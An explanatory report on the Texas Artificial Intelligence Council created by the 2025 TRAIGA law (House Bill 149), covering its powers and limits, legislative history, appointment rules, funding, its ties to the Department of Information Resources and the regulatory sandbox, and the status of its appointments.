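# The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council: Membership, Appointments and Administrative Home

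## What is the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, and what may it do?

The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council is an advisory body with seven seats that studies how people and institutions in Texas use artificial intelligence (AI), makes recommendations to the state legislature and state agencies, and trains public employees. The legislature created it in 2025 through the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), also known as House Bill 149, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The council's powers come from Chapter 554 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*. It cannot make rules, fine a company or overrule an agency, and nobody has to follow its advice. The Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, provides its administrative support.

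TRAIGA is mostly a list of prohibited uses. The final text of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system to incite suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. It also bans government bodies from social scoring and some kinds of biometric identification, and requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system. The attorney general enforces the act, and the council has no part in enforcement. A company that receives a notice of violation has 60 days to fix the problem. After that it risks a civil penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it does not, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. Licensing agencies can add sanctions, but only if a licensee has been found in violation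 and the attorney general recommends it. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

### Eleven purposes

Section 554.001 lists eleven purposes for the council, several of which overlap. The broadest concern ethics and public safety. The council is supposed to "ensure" that AI systems in Texas are ethical and serve the public interest, but it cannot compel anyone. Instead, it can advise the legislature on the ethical and legal use of AI and make recommendations about the Penal Code and Chapter 82 of the Civil Practice and Remedies Code, the state's product liability law. For example, it could send lawmakers a memo on who should pay when an AI product causes harm after a software update, with a proposed amendment to Chapter 82.

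Other purposes could lead to less regulation. The council is to identify laws that impede AI innovation and recommend reforms, and to conduct and publish a study of the current regulatory environment. The study, which is the most concrete product on the list, might include an inventory of licensing rules that assume a human does the work, with a recommendation on whether to keep each one.

The council's tasks also include finding ways to make state government more efficient through AI and making recommendations to the agencies concerned. It might, for example, compare how different agencies use AI to sort applications or answer routine questions from the public. The information for such a comparison should exist, because TRAIGA requires DIR to collect an evaluation from every state agency of its use of AI. The act does not require DIR to share those evaluations with the council.

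Two of the council's purposes concern the power of technology companies. One is to evaluate possible regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over its regulators, and disproportionate burdens on smaller innovators. The other is to evaluate technology companies' influence on other companies and determine whether anyone is using AI tools "designed to censor competitors or users". For example, the council could report on whether a large platform's ranking system buries its rivals' products. Chapter 554 does not give the council power to demand documents, so it would have to rely on public information and whatever companies chose to share.

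The remaining purposes concern the regulatory sandbox, a DIR program that lets approved participants test AI systems for a limited time without the usual state licenses. The council receives DIR's reports on the program and recommends improvements, such as a shorter test period for medical systems. Chapter 553, which governs the sandbox, requires DIR to consult the council when creating the program. It also lets the council recommend removing a participant whose system poses an undue risk to the public or breaks a law that the program has not waived, though DIR makes the decision.

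### What it must do, and what it may do

Training is the only public service that Chapter 554 requires the council to provide. The council must run courses on using AI systems, open to state agencies and local governments. It must also elect a vice chair and sign a memorandum of understanding with DIR.

The council "may" report to the legislature on the use of AI in Texas, and it may report on legal compliance, ethical implications, data privacy and security, and liability, but it does not have to. It is less clear whether the council must study the regulatory environment. That study is among the things the council "is created to" do, which sounds like an obligation, but the subchapter on powers and duties does not mention it.

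The legislature set no deadline for the first training program, the study or the memorandum with DIR, and no schedule for reports. In the same act, however, it gave the attorney general until September 1, 2026 to put a complaint form online and required DIR to report to the legislature on the sandbox every year.

Under Section 9 of TRAIGA, a state agency need not carry out a mandatory duty in any fiscal year for which the legislature has not specifically appropriated money for that duty. The agency may still carry it out with other funds. If it does not, it must certify that to the Legislative Budget Board, with an estimate of the cost. Section 9 does not define "state agency". If the term includes the council, the council need not carry out even its training duty in a year without a specific appropriation.

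### Three limits

Section 554.103 sets three prohibitions. One is that the council may not adopt rules or issue guidance that is binding on any entity. This rules out a compulsory safety test for chatbots, a register of AI developers, or a code of ethics that agencies must follow, though the council could still publish the same code as a suggestion. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), TRAIGA expressly gives rule-making authority only to DIR, under the section on sandbox applications.

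The council also may not interfere with or override the operation of a state agency. It can tell an agency that its fraud-detection software looks unreliable, but it cannot order the agency to switch off the software, delay a purchase or reverse a decision. It could not stop the attorney general from pursuing a case either.

Finally, the council may not perform any duty or exercise any power that "this chapter" (Chapter 554) does not grant. It therefore has no implied power to issue subpoenas, impose fines or rule on consumer complaints. Read literally, the limit would also bar the council from recommending removals from the sandbox, because that power is in Chapter 553. A court would probably read the two chapters together, since the legislature enacted them in one bill, but someone could still argue for the literal reading.

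Short descriptions of the council often miss these limits. The summary in *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, says the council was established "to regulate AI", which it cannot do. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* is more careful. It accepts that the council has no formal rule-making power but objects that it adds to a new regulatory architecture with long-term implications. The objection has some merit because TRAIGA protects a defendant who discovers a violation by following guidelines from "applicable state agencies". If a court counted the council as such an agency, its non-binding advice could acquire some legal weight. But Chapter 554 directs most of the council's guidance to the legislature, not to companies, so the effect would probably be small.

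### The 2023 advisory council

Texas previously had a body with a similar name, the Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council. Governor Greg Abbott created it in June 2023 by signing House Bill 2060, by Representative Giovanni Capriglione and Senator Tan Parker. Its subject was narrower than the present council's. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Establishes New Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2023), its members would "study and monitor" AI that state agencies developed, employed or procured, so it covered private companies only as suppliers.

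The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* also provided for seven seats, but filled them differently. A House member and a senator served as co-chairs, and DIR's executive director or a designee held the third seat. The governor appointed the other four members: two academics, one specializing in ethics and one in AI, and two experts, one on the use of AI in law enforcement and one in constitutional and legal rights. Capriglione and Parker became the co-chairs, and the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF Commends Governor Greg Abbott, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick* lists the governor's appointees as John Bash, Mark Stone, Dean Teffer and Angela Wilkins.

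The 2023 advisory council had a set timetable, which the present council does not. The bill called for appointments by October 1, 2023 and a first meeting by November 1. Agencies had until July 1, 2024 to submit inventories of their automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or supports government decisions. The advisory council then had to review the inventories, assess whether the state needed a code of ethics for AI, and report to the legislature by December 1, 2024. It ceased to exist on January 1, 2025 under an expiry clause in the bill. The present council is therefore a new body. It is also separate from the public-sector advisory board, which the legislature created in the same 2025 session.

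### How the council lost its rule-making power

The present council first appeared in a draft bill from October 2024, while the 2023 body was still at work. Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* proposed a far more demanding law than the one Texas eventually enacted, with impact assessments and reporting duties for "high-risk" AI systems and a stronger council inside the governor's office. State agencies could have asked the council for written advisory opinions. If a company discovered that a high-risk system it had deployed had discriminated against someone, it would have had ten days to notify affected consumers and the authorities, including the council.

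The draft also let the council adopt rules, including "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment". The reach of this power is debatable. The rules had to be necessary to administer the council's duties, and the draft attached its fines to a different chapter, so it is unclear whether a company that ignored the council's standards would have faced a penalty. Still, the draft expressly granted rule-making power, and the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709*, which Capriglione filed in December 2024, kept that grant word for word. The bill also tasked the council with investigating regulatory capture and censorship by technology companies.

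The proposed rule-making power was dropped in March 2025, when Capriglione replaced House Bill 1709 with House Bill 149. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as filed, barred the council from issuing rules or binding guidance and replaced its advisory opinions with optional reports to the legislature. It also moved the council from the governor's office to DIR. The filed text contains an unfinished sentence, which limits the council's duties to "providing evaluations" and breaks off at a comma.

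| Text | Rules | Opinions and reports | Technology companies | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, October 2024 | May adopt rules, including ethical standards | Advisory opinions for state agencies | Not mentioned | Receives applications |
| House Bill 1709, December 2024 | May adopt rules, including ethical standards | Advisory opinions for state agencies | Investigates and evaluates | Receives applications |
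| House Bill 149 as filed, March 2025 | No rules, and nothing "construed as" guidance | Optional reports to the legislature | Investigates and evaluates | Receives applications, monitors the program |
| House Bill 149 as the House passed it, April 2025 | No rules or binding guidance | Optional reports to the legislature | Investigates and evaluates | Monitors the program |
| TRAIGA as enacted | No rules or binding guidance | Optional reports to the legislature | Evaluates | Receives DIR's reports |

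Later changes were smaller, and not all of them weakened the council. The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency's *Bill Analysis* shows that the committee gave sandbox applications to DIR but narrowed the ban on guidance to binding guidance, which left the council free to give advice. The committee also dropped a clause that would have capped the council's cost at four percent of DIR's budget. In May a Senate committee struck the word "investigate", replaced monitoring of the sandbox with the receipt of reports, and cut the number of seats. The same rewrite of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* let the council recommend removing a sandbox participant based on its own finding of a problem, where the House version had required a finding by another agency. The funding condition in Section 9 came last, after the Senate committee stage.

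Neither legislative analysis explains why the council lost its rule-making power. The House committee's comparison starts from House Bill 149 as filed, which had already dropped it. According to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), House Bill 1709 met "aggressive pushback from the tech industry and free-market groups", and its replacement was much narrower. Capriglione told NY1 (2025) that the bill had been "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk. The rule-making power was probably dropped for the same reason as the duties on high-risk systems, but this is an inference from the timing. As late as May 20, 2025, the Senate Research Center reproduced a statement of intent that still described the council's role as to "support innovation and oversee compliance", although on compliance the enacted text only permits the council to write a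 report.

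## Who appoints the seven members, and who may serve?

Under Section 554.002, the governor appoints three of the council's seven members, the lieutenant governor two, and the speaker of the Texas House of Representatives two. Because the lieutenant governor presides over the Texas Senate, the leaders of the two legislative chambers together appoint four members, one more than the governor. The governor also chooses the chair, who can be any of the seven members. The members elect a vice chair from among themselves.

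The governor appoints three of the seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker appoint two each. No officer appoints a majority, but the appointees of any two officers form a majority. The governor's appointees and those of either other officer total five, and the lieutenant governor's and speaker's appointees total four. Chapter 554 does not require members to vote with the officer who appointed them.

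The council needs four members present for a quorum, even if only four of its seven seats are filled. Section 312.015 of the Government Code sets a state board's quorum at a majority unless another law provides otherwise, and Chapter 554 does not. The Texas Legislative Council's *Drafting Manual* (2025), a guide for the staff who write the state's bills, explains that this means a majority of the seats the law creates, not of the people currently serving. The governor's three appointees could not form a quorum by themselves, so at least two appointing officers have to act before the council can do any formal business.

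### Terms of office

Members serve staggered four-year terms, with three or four terms expiring every two years. This keeps some experienced members on the council when others leave. To start the cycle, some of the first members have to serve less than four years, because otherwise all seven terms would expire at the same time.

Sections 8 to 10, which close the final text of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, do not mention the first appointments or shorter initial terms, though bills often cover these in their closing sections. The *Drafting Manual* has a model clause for adding members to a board, which requires the governor to make the appointments "promptly after this Act takes effect" and gives the date each new member's term ends. Terms on the manual's sample board expire on February 1 of odd-numbered years, while Chapter 554 sets no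 calendar date.

Suppose, for illustration, that all seven members took their seats on February 1, 2027. The appointing officers could agree that one appointee of each would serve until February 1, 2029, and the other four until February 1, 2031. Their successors would serve full four-year terms, so three seats would come up in 2029, four in 2031, three in 2033 and so on. Each officer would then have at least one seat to fill every two years. But the governor's three appointees could instead take all the short terms, and then only the governor would have seats to fill in 2029. Chapter 554 does not settle who decides which members serve the short terms.

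The members' four-year terms raise a constitutional question because they fit neither of two rules in the Texas Constitution. Article XVI, Section 30, which FindLaw reproduces, limits terms of office to two years unless the constitution sets their length. Section 30a makes an exception for state boards, but the text in Texas Legal Guide's *Article XVI, Section 30a of the Texas Constitution* provides for six-year terms, with about a third of the seats turning over every two years.

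Council members probably do not hold an "office" in the constitutional sense. According to the Texas Legislative Council, the limits apply only to people who exercise some of the state's sovereign authority largely independently of others. In Opinion GA-0021 (2003), the attorney general concluded that members of purely advisory boards do not exercise such authority, and that a board's status depends on its powers rather than its name. The AI council cannot make binding rules or overrule an agency, so its members' four-year terms are probably valid.

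### Who qualifies

Section 554.003 requires every member to live in Texas and to have "knowledge or expertise" in at least one of seven fields:

- AI systems
- managing the risks of AI systems
- privacy and data security
- technological or legal ethics
- public policy and regulation
- making government more efficient and effective
- fair markets and anticompetitive conduct

The test applies to each member separately, so the seven members do not have to cover all seven fields between them. Seven specialists in public policy would satisfy the law even if none of them had ever worked on an AI system, and so would seven engineers with no background in ethics or competition law. The appointing officers do not have to coordinate their choices either. By contrast, the Texas Government Code's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* reserved the governor's seats on the 2023 advisory council for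 particular kinds of expert.

The standard for each member is also loose. "Knowledge" is enough without "expertise", and Chapter 554 does not require a degree, a license or a minimum number of years in the field. It does not assign anyone to check an appointee's credentials, so in practice the appointing officer decides who qualifies.

The act also does not define the "members of the public" whom the officers appoint. An earlier version of the bill used the phrase for the council's ordinary members and listed two legislators separately, so the phrase probably excludes sitting legislators. It does not obviously exclude a technology company's executives or lobbyists.

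Most of the governor's appointments require a "qualified voter", which among other things means an adult US citizen registered to vote in Texas, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Application Process*. Chapter 554 requires only residence, so its wording would allow a noncitizen who lives in Texas to serve. Applicants send the governor's office a form, a résumé and a photograph, and for most appointments the applicant's state senator must approve the choice before the governor makes it. Those steps do not apply to the lieutenant governor's and speaker's appointees.

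### The optional advisory board

The council can make up for missing expertise by creating an advisory board, which Section 554.002(d) allows but does not require. The board's members must come from the public and have expertise "directly related to the council's functions", including technical, ethical and regulatory subjects. This test is stricter than the one for the council itself because it requires expertise, not just knowledge.

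The council decides the other details. The subsection does not set the board's size or its members' terms, and it does not require board members to live in Texas. A council of lawyers and policy specialists could, for instance, ask machine-learning researchers from universities in several states to review a draft report. The subsection does not give the board a vote on the council or any power of its own.

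An expert board under Section 554.002(d) would add another similar name to the state's list. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Alphabetical List* of bodies to which the governor makes appointments already has separate entries for the council and the public-sector advisory board. The expert board would be different from both, and the council would need enough members before it could create one.

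### From ten members to seven

For most of the bill's passage, the council was to have ten members, made up of eight members of the public, a nonvoting senator and a nonvoting House member. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* contained this design as filed, and AGORA dates the filing to March 14, 2025. The House kept the design when it passed the bill by 146 votes to 3 on April 23.

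| | House version, April 2025 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Governor appoints | 4 | 3 |
| Lieutenant governor appoints | 2, plus a nonvoting senator | 2 |
| Speaker appoints | 2, plus a nonvoting House member | 2 |
| Voting members | 8 | 7 |
| All members | 10 | 7 |
| Terms expiring every two years | 4 | 3 or 4 |

The change happened in the Senate. On April 30, 2025, the Senate Research Center still described a council of ten. On May 21, the Senate's business and commerce committee reported the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149* (2025), which had seven seats and no legislators. The full Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 on May 23, and the House accepted the Senate's amendments 121 to 17 on May 30.

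The bill texts contain no explanation for the smaller council. In the House version, the governor would have appointed four of the eight voting members, and the lieutenant governor and speaker would have appointed the other four. Either group could have blocked a proposal by voting together. In the final version, the governor appoints three of the seven members, and the four appointed by the two legislative leaders can outvote them. The legislature lost its two nonvoting seats. The list of qualifications barely changed.

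### What the appointment rules leave out

Chapter 554 has no deadline for appointments and no rules on vacancies, Senate confirmation, removal, pay or conflicts of interest. Other bills are more thorough, such as Senate Bill 2312, which created an advisory committee in the same 2025 session. Counsel Stack's *Texas § 438.104* lists separate sections in that law on terms and vacancies and on reimbursement for expenses. General Texas law fills some of the gaps in Chapter 554, but much of it applies only to public officers, which council members probably are not.

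**Deadline.** The act sets no deadline for an appointing officer to fill a seat. There is probably no general deadline either. If there were, the *Drafting Manual* would have little reason to recommend that bills tell the governor to appoint "promptly".

If a member resigns mid-term, Section 554.002 is most naturally read to mean that the officer who appointed the member also appoints the replacement. Article IV, Section 12 of the Texas Constitution lets the governor fill vacancies in state offices unless another law provides otherwise. Using that power to replace the speaker's appointee would be strange, since Section 554.002 assigns that choice to the speaker.

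According to the Office of the Texas Governor, the constitution generally keeps appointees in place after their terms expire until someone replaces them. Under a recent amendment, unpaid appointees whose positions require Senate confirmation must leave by the end of the first regular legislative session that begins after their term expires. That limit would not apply to council members if their seats do not require confirmation.

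The council's members probably do not need Senate confirmation. The governor's office notes that the constitution requires confirmation for most boards and commissions, but that rule, in Article IV, Section 12, concerns state offices. Chapter 554 also lacks the words "with the advice and consent of the senate", which the *Drafting Manual* uses in its model for a board of the governor's appointees. The constitutional rule covers only the governor's appointments, so it would not reach the four members whom the lieutenant governor and speaker choose. DIR's own governing board is different, and the Texas Senate's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2025) lists a nominee to DIR for the nominations committee's hearing on March 31, 2025.

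This conclusion is less certain for the governor's three appointees. If the Senate treated their positions as state offices, it could insist on a vote, but that would also call the four-year terms into question.

Article XV, Section 9 of the constitution lets a governor remove an officer whom that governor appointed if two-thirds of the senators present agree. It gives no such power to the lieutenant governor or the speaker. If council members are not officers, the section does not cover the governor's appointees either. An appointing officer who lost confidence in a member might then have to wait for the term to end or ask for a resignation. Chapter 554 does not list grounds for removal, such as missing meetings or moving out of Texas.

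**Pay.** The chapter provides no salary, daily allowance or travel expenses for members. Chapter 2110 of the Government Code has general rules on reimbursing members of advisory committees, but it may not apply, because it covers committees whose primary function is to advise an executive agency and the council directs much of its advice to the legislature. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) included no member pay in its cost estimate and assumed that existing resources could absorb the council's administrative costs. Members will probably serve without pay, and reimbursement for travel to Austin may depend on the budget.

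### Conflicts of interest

The lack of a conflict-of-interest rule matters more for this council than for most advisory bodies because one of its tasks is to evaluate regulatory capture. For example, the governor could appoint a Texas lawyer who handles public policy for a large AI developer, since the lawyer would clearly have knowledge of "public policy and regulation." Chapter 554 would not require the lawyer to disclose the job or step aside when the council writes a report on whether large AI developers have too much influence over regulators.

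The founder of a small AI company would have a conflict too, since the company could gain from findings against a larger rival.

The *Drafting Manual* includes a model clause that bars people from a board if they have to register as lobbyists because of paid work for a profession related to the board's operation. Chapter 554 has no such clause. The clause would be only a partial solution, because it would not bar an employee or investor who did no lobbying.

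General ethics law may not cover the council's members. Under Section 572.051 of the Government Code, state officers and employees should not accept gifts or outside work, or make investments, that could compromise their judgment, but an unpaid adviser may be neither an officer nor an employee. Section 572.058 is stronger because it requires a board member with a private interest in a decision to disclose it publicly and not take part. However, it applies to boards that have "policy direction over a state agency". The council cannot override any agency, so the section probably does not apply to it unless a court treated the council as a state agency itself. The Office of the Texas Governor says many boards require members to disclose their personal finances, but Chapter 554 does not require this of council members.

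Loose rules on who may serve have some advantages. Many people who understand advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them, so a strict ban would shrink the pool of candidates. The council's advice also binds nobody, and no single appointing officer can fill it with allies. But a report on capture is useful only if readers trust its authors, and that trust matters more because the report has no legal force. The council could deal with much of the problem itself by publishing its members' financial interests and agreeing that anyone with a stake in a finding will not work on it. The council may not issue binding rules, but that probably would not prevent this step, because a voluntary code for its own members would not bind any outside body.

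## What does attachment to the Department of Information Resources mean?

Section 554.001(b) attaches the council "administratively" to DIR and requires the department to provide administrative support, but the council is not a division of the department. This arrangement can save a small body the expense of its own payroll, purchasing and computer systems. Chapter 554 gives DIR no seat on the council, no say in appointments and no power to edit or hold back the council's reports. The 2023 advisory council had closer ties to the department because DIR's executive director or a designee was one of its seven members.

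The council has no authority over DIR either. Because it may not override a state agency, it cannot direct the department's staff or spending.

### The department

DIR runs technology that other public bodies in Texas share, including data centers, cloud hosting, a secure statewide network and the texas.gov website. As of August 2026, Tony Sauerhoff was its executive director and the state's chief information officer, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The department has its own governing board, and Sauerhoff reports to it on the department's AI work.

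A 2025 law requires DIR to transfer its cybersecurity functions to a new agency, Texas Cyber Command, by December 31, 2026. In the same session, the legislature passed House Bill 2818, which created an AI division inside DIR. The Legislative Budget Board estimated that the division would cost about $8.1 million over two years. Chapter 554 does not assign any of the division's staff to the council.

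Unlike the council, DIR can also adopt rules on AI. In February 2026, DIR's board adopted rules that set a statewide code of ethics for AI and minimum standards for state agencies that buy, build or use AI systems, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. The council could only recommend changes to these rules.

### The memorandum of understanding

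Section 554.001(c) requires DIR and the council to enter into a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on how they will work together. The memorandum matters more than such agreements often do, because DIR must provide support only "as provided by this section" and the section leaves nearly all the detail to the memorandum. The chapter does not define administrative support or name anyone to settle a disagreement over the terms. DIR cannot make the agreement alone, so the council probably needs enough members for a quorum before the two can enter into it.

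The memorandum must cover three subjects:

1. **The support the council needs.** The text refers to the support that the council "requires" to fulfill its purposes, so the starting point is the council's needs and not whatever DIR has to spare. Meeting rooms, a website, bookkeeping and help with public records requests would all plainly count. Research is more doubtful. For its study of the state's regulatory environment, the council might want DIR's analysts to do some of the work, but DIR could reply that this is not *administrative* support.

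2. **Reimbursement of DIR's administrative expenses.** Here the money flows from the council to the department. The memorandum might set a flat annual fee or have DIR bill the council for the hours its staff spend. Chapter 554 sets no rate or ceiling. It also gives the council no income, such as fees or fines, so the council could pay only with money from the legislature or some other lawful source.

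3. **Anything else necessary for efficient operation.** This could include how quickly DIR must answer the council's requests, who keeps its records, and whether it can see the evaluations of AI use that DIR collects from state agencies. The memorandum could not give the council new powers, because Section 554.103 limits it to those in the chapter.

Training clearly fits under the third heading. The council must run AI courses for state agencies and local governments, but a separate law already requires certain state and local employees to complete a certified AI awareness course every year. According to Industry Insider, DIR must certify at least five such programs, in consultation with the public-sector advisory board, and also offers a free course. Chapter 554 does not specify whether the council's courses would count toward the annual requirement. DIR and the council could agree that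 the council will submit its courses for certification or teach subjects the awareness courses leave out, such as how to evaluate a vendor's claims.

### The council's own staff

Section 554.004 lets the council employ its own executive director and any other staff it needs. The section does not require DIR's approval for a hire, cap the number of employees or set their salaries. The council could therefore have a small office, with an executive director to manage its work and a lawyer or policy analyst to draft reports, while DIR handled the payroll.

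The council could also hire nobody, since the section allows hiring but does not require it. Its seven part-time members might prefer to rely on DIR at first. That would be cheaper, but the members would have to do most of the research themselves unless DIR agreed to interpret "administrative support" broadly enough to include research.

### Cost and funding

The Legislative Budget Board, which estimates the cost of bills for lawmakers, projected that House Bill 149 would cost $24.9 million over the two fiscal years ending August 31, 2027. It expected the bill to require 20 new state employees, eight at DIR and 12 in the attorney general's office.

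| Estimated cost | DIR | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| New positions | 8 | 12 |
| Salaries per year | $1.07 million | $1.27 million |
| Technology | $3 million per year | $4.1 million in the first year, then about $81,000 per year |
| Outside experts | None listed | $4 million per year |

The table leaves out employee benefits, equipment and a small project-management contract. DIR's technology costs are all for the regulatory sandbox: $2 million a year for cloud hosting and computing, and $1 million for audits and outside support. The estimate is uncertain because each AI system in the program could cost between $50,000 and $400,000.

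None of this money was for the council. DIR's eight positions are two systems analysts, two programmers, a compliance analyst, a contract specialist, a program coordinator and a technical writer, and the council does not appear in the descriptions of their work. The estimate also includes no salary for an executive director. The board's assumption that existing resources could cover the council's administrative costs is plausible for a few meetings a year, but less so for a council that hires staff, publishes a major study and trains employees across the state.

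The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the reimbursement clause, because the council has little to reimburse if DIR absorbs the costs and needs a budget if DIR bills it for them.

House Bill 149 appropriated no money, and it is unclear whether the state budget provided any for this purpose. The Legislative Budget Board's *CCRSB1 Summary* shows about $1.72 billion for DIR in the negotiated 2026–27 budget. Of that, $142.9 million depended on the passage of other bills, but the summary does not break this sum down by bill. DIR took on several new duties in the 2025 session, so the $142.9 million is not evidence of funding for TRAIGA. Neither the cost estimate nor the budget summary gives a separate figure for the council.

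The missing figure matters legally because Section 9 of TRAIGA excuses state agencies from mandatory duties that the legislature has not specifically funded. DIR is clearly a state agency, so in a year without a specific appropriation it could argue that it does not have to support the council, enter into the memorandum or create the sandbox. Section 9 would still allow it to do all three with other money.

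DIR may have other money to use, from the fees it charges public bodies for its services. The Texas House of Representatives' *Suspending limitations on the conference committee jurisdiction for S.B. 1* (2025) sets out a budget provision on DIR's surpluses. If the balance in one of its accounts exceeds 10 percent of that account's revenue (4 percent for the telecommunications account), DIR may spend the excess on cybersecurity or AI in place of general state funds. The provision does not define AI purposes, so supporting the council might qualify. But it mainly replaces one source of money with another, and DIR would need the Legislative Budget Board's written approval to spend the general funds it saved.

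Funding may become clearer in the next budget. DIR has asked for about $7.1 million for AI in fiscal years 2028 and 2029, as Industry Insider's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI* reported in August 2026. The request covers AI governance and training, help for agencies that adopt AI tools, the sandbox programs, and staff support for appointed AI advisory bodies, which probably include the council and the public-sector advisory board. The legislature could change or reject the request.

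### How the sandbox links the two bodies

Apart from support services, the main legal connection between DIR and the council is the regulatory sandbox. DIR runs the program and makes the decisions, while the council advises at the beginning and reviews the program later. For example, a company might want to test an AI system that fits hearing aids, work for which a person would need a state license.

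Before the company can apply, DIR has to create the program "in consultation with the council". The council is entitled to give its views, but DIR does not have to follow them. Chapter 553 does not list the subjects DIR must raise or cover the case in which the council has no members. A strict reading would require DIR to wait for appointments, while a looser one would put its duty to create the program first and allow it to consult the council once members are appointed.

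The company then applies to DIR. It must describe the system and its intended use, assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how it would limit any harm, and prove that it complies with federal AI laws. Both DIR and the agency that licenses hearing-aid fitters must approve the test. The council has no vote, and Chapter 553 does not require DIR to show the application to the council.

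If the company is approved, it can test the system for up to 36 months, and DIR may extend the test for good cause. During that time, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for breaking a rule the program has waived. TRAIGA's own prohibitions still apply, so the company could not, for example, design the system to discriminate unlawfully against older customers.

Every quarter the company must send DIR a report on the system's performance, its efforts to reduce risks, and feedback from users. DIR must protect the trade secrets and other sensitive information it receives. The reports do not automatically go to the council.

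One of the council's purposes under Section 554.001 is to "receive reports" from DIR about the sandbox, but Chapter 553 does not instruct DIR to send them, so it is unclear what the council will receive. The only report the chapter requires from DIR is an annual one to the legislature, covering the number of participants, the overall performance and impact of the systems, and recommended changes to the law. DIR could send the council a copy.

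An annual overview would help the council judge the program as a whole, but would be a poor basis for a recommendation to remove one participant. If the hearing-aid system started setting the volume dangerously high, the company's quarterly report might show it months before the annual report did. The memorandum could solve this by giving the council regular summaries of each test, with trade secrets removed.

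Finally, the council recommends improvements to the program. Section 554.001 does not specify who should receive the recommendations, and the right audience depends on the proposal. DIR could add a question to the application form by changing its own rules, but only the legislature could shorten the 36-month limit for medical systems. DIR does not have to adopt the council's proposals or explain why it rejects them. DIR's annual report must also contain recommendations, so lawmakers could receive conflicting advice from the two bodies.

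This review role is the best argument for giving the council at least one employee of its own. If DIR's staff drafted the council's recommendations, they would be assessing their own department's program and might be reluctant to criticize it. An executive director who answered to the council would be freer to criticize it. But DIR's staff will know the program best, so even an independent director would depend on their cooperation.

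### The other sandbox

DIR also runs an AI sandbox for state agencies, which the legislature created through Senate Bill 1964 in 2025. It is easy to confuse with the TRAIGA program because DIR administers both.

| | TRAIGA sandbox | Senate Bill 1964 sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Private companies | Public bodies |
| Purpose | Test AI systems without the usual state licenses | Try out AI systems for government work before deploying them |
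| Council's role | Consulted on its creation, receives reports, recommends improvements and removals | None under Chapter 554 |

The TRAIGA program mainly offers legal protection. The Senate Bill 1964 program gives public bodies a controlled technical environment and helps them work with vendors before they put a system into use. Industry Insider reports that DIR restricts access to these environments and can shut one down and delete the data after a test. A state agency might use one to check that a chatbot answers questions about benefits correctly before opening it to the public.

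The programs also had separate cost estimates. The Legislative Budget Board projected that Senate Bill 1964 as a whole, which covers more than the sandbox, would require ten new positions and would cost about $3.3 million in the first year and $4 million in each later year.

The council's formal role is limited to the TRAIGA program because Section 554.001 refers specifically to the sandbox "under Chapter 553". The council could still comment on the other sandbox as part of its general work on AI in state government, but TRAIGA doesn't require DIR to consult it or send it reports about that program. The two programs may be less separate inside the department, because Section 553.054 requires DIR to coordinate its work under the various AI laws, including by sharing information and personnel, so the same employees could work on both.

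## Who has been named to the council?

Probably nobody had been named to the council as of early December 2026. The latest dated evidence is from August 2026, when DIR's executive director, Tony Sauerhoff, told the department's board that appointments were still pending, according to Industry Insider. TRAIGA had been in force for more than seven months by then, and Industry Insider gave no reason for the delay. Sauerhoff's remark does not completely rule out that one appointing officer had filled a seat while the others had not, and DIR has no part in the appointments.

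No news of an appointment had followed by early December. The lack of news is weaker evidence than Sauerhoff's statement, because the governor announces appointments in batches and a seat on a small advisory body rarely makes headlines. For example, *Governor Abbott announces latest slate of appointments* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), dated September 4, covers a task force on family violence, the Gulf Coast Authority and a workforce board, but not the council. The governor's notices also cannot show whether all seven seats are filled, since the lieutenant governor and the speaker fill four of them.

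Appointments to the 2023 advisory council were also late, despite a statutory deadline of October 1, 2023. Abbott announced his four choices on February 23, 2024, almost five months after the deadline (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Four To Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council*, 2024). So even if Chapter 554 had set a deadline, the present council's seats might not have been filled on time.

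### Eight appointees to a different board

A search for the council's members is likely to turn up eight members of a different body, the public-sector advisory board. Abbott appointed them on November 6, 2025, before TRAIGA took effect. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025) lists them with terms that expire on September 1, 2027.

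| Appointee | Position at the time |
|---|---|
| Heather Hall | Chief information officer, Texas Workforce Commission |
| Sylvia Hernandez Kauffman | Chief information officer, Texas Health and Human Services Commission |
| Tina McLeod | Chief information officer, Office of the Attorney General |
| Anh Selissen | Chief information officer, Texas Department of Transportation |
| Ronald Steffa | Chief financial officer, Texas Department of Criminal Justice |
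| David Bolduc | Head of the Office of Public Insurance Counsel |
| Jaclyn Beerens | Vice president of consulting services, CGI |
| Josh Chacona | Regional vice president of solution engineering, Snowflake |

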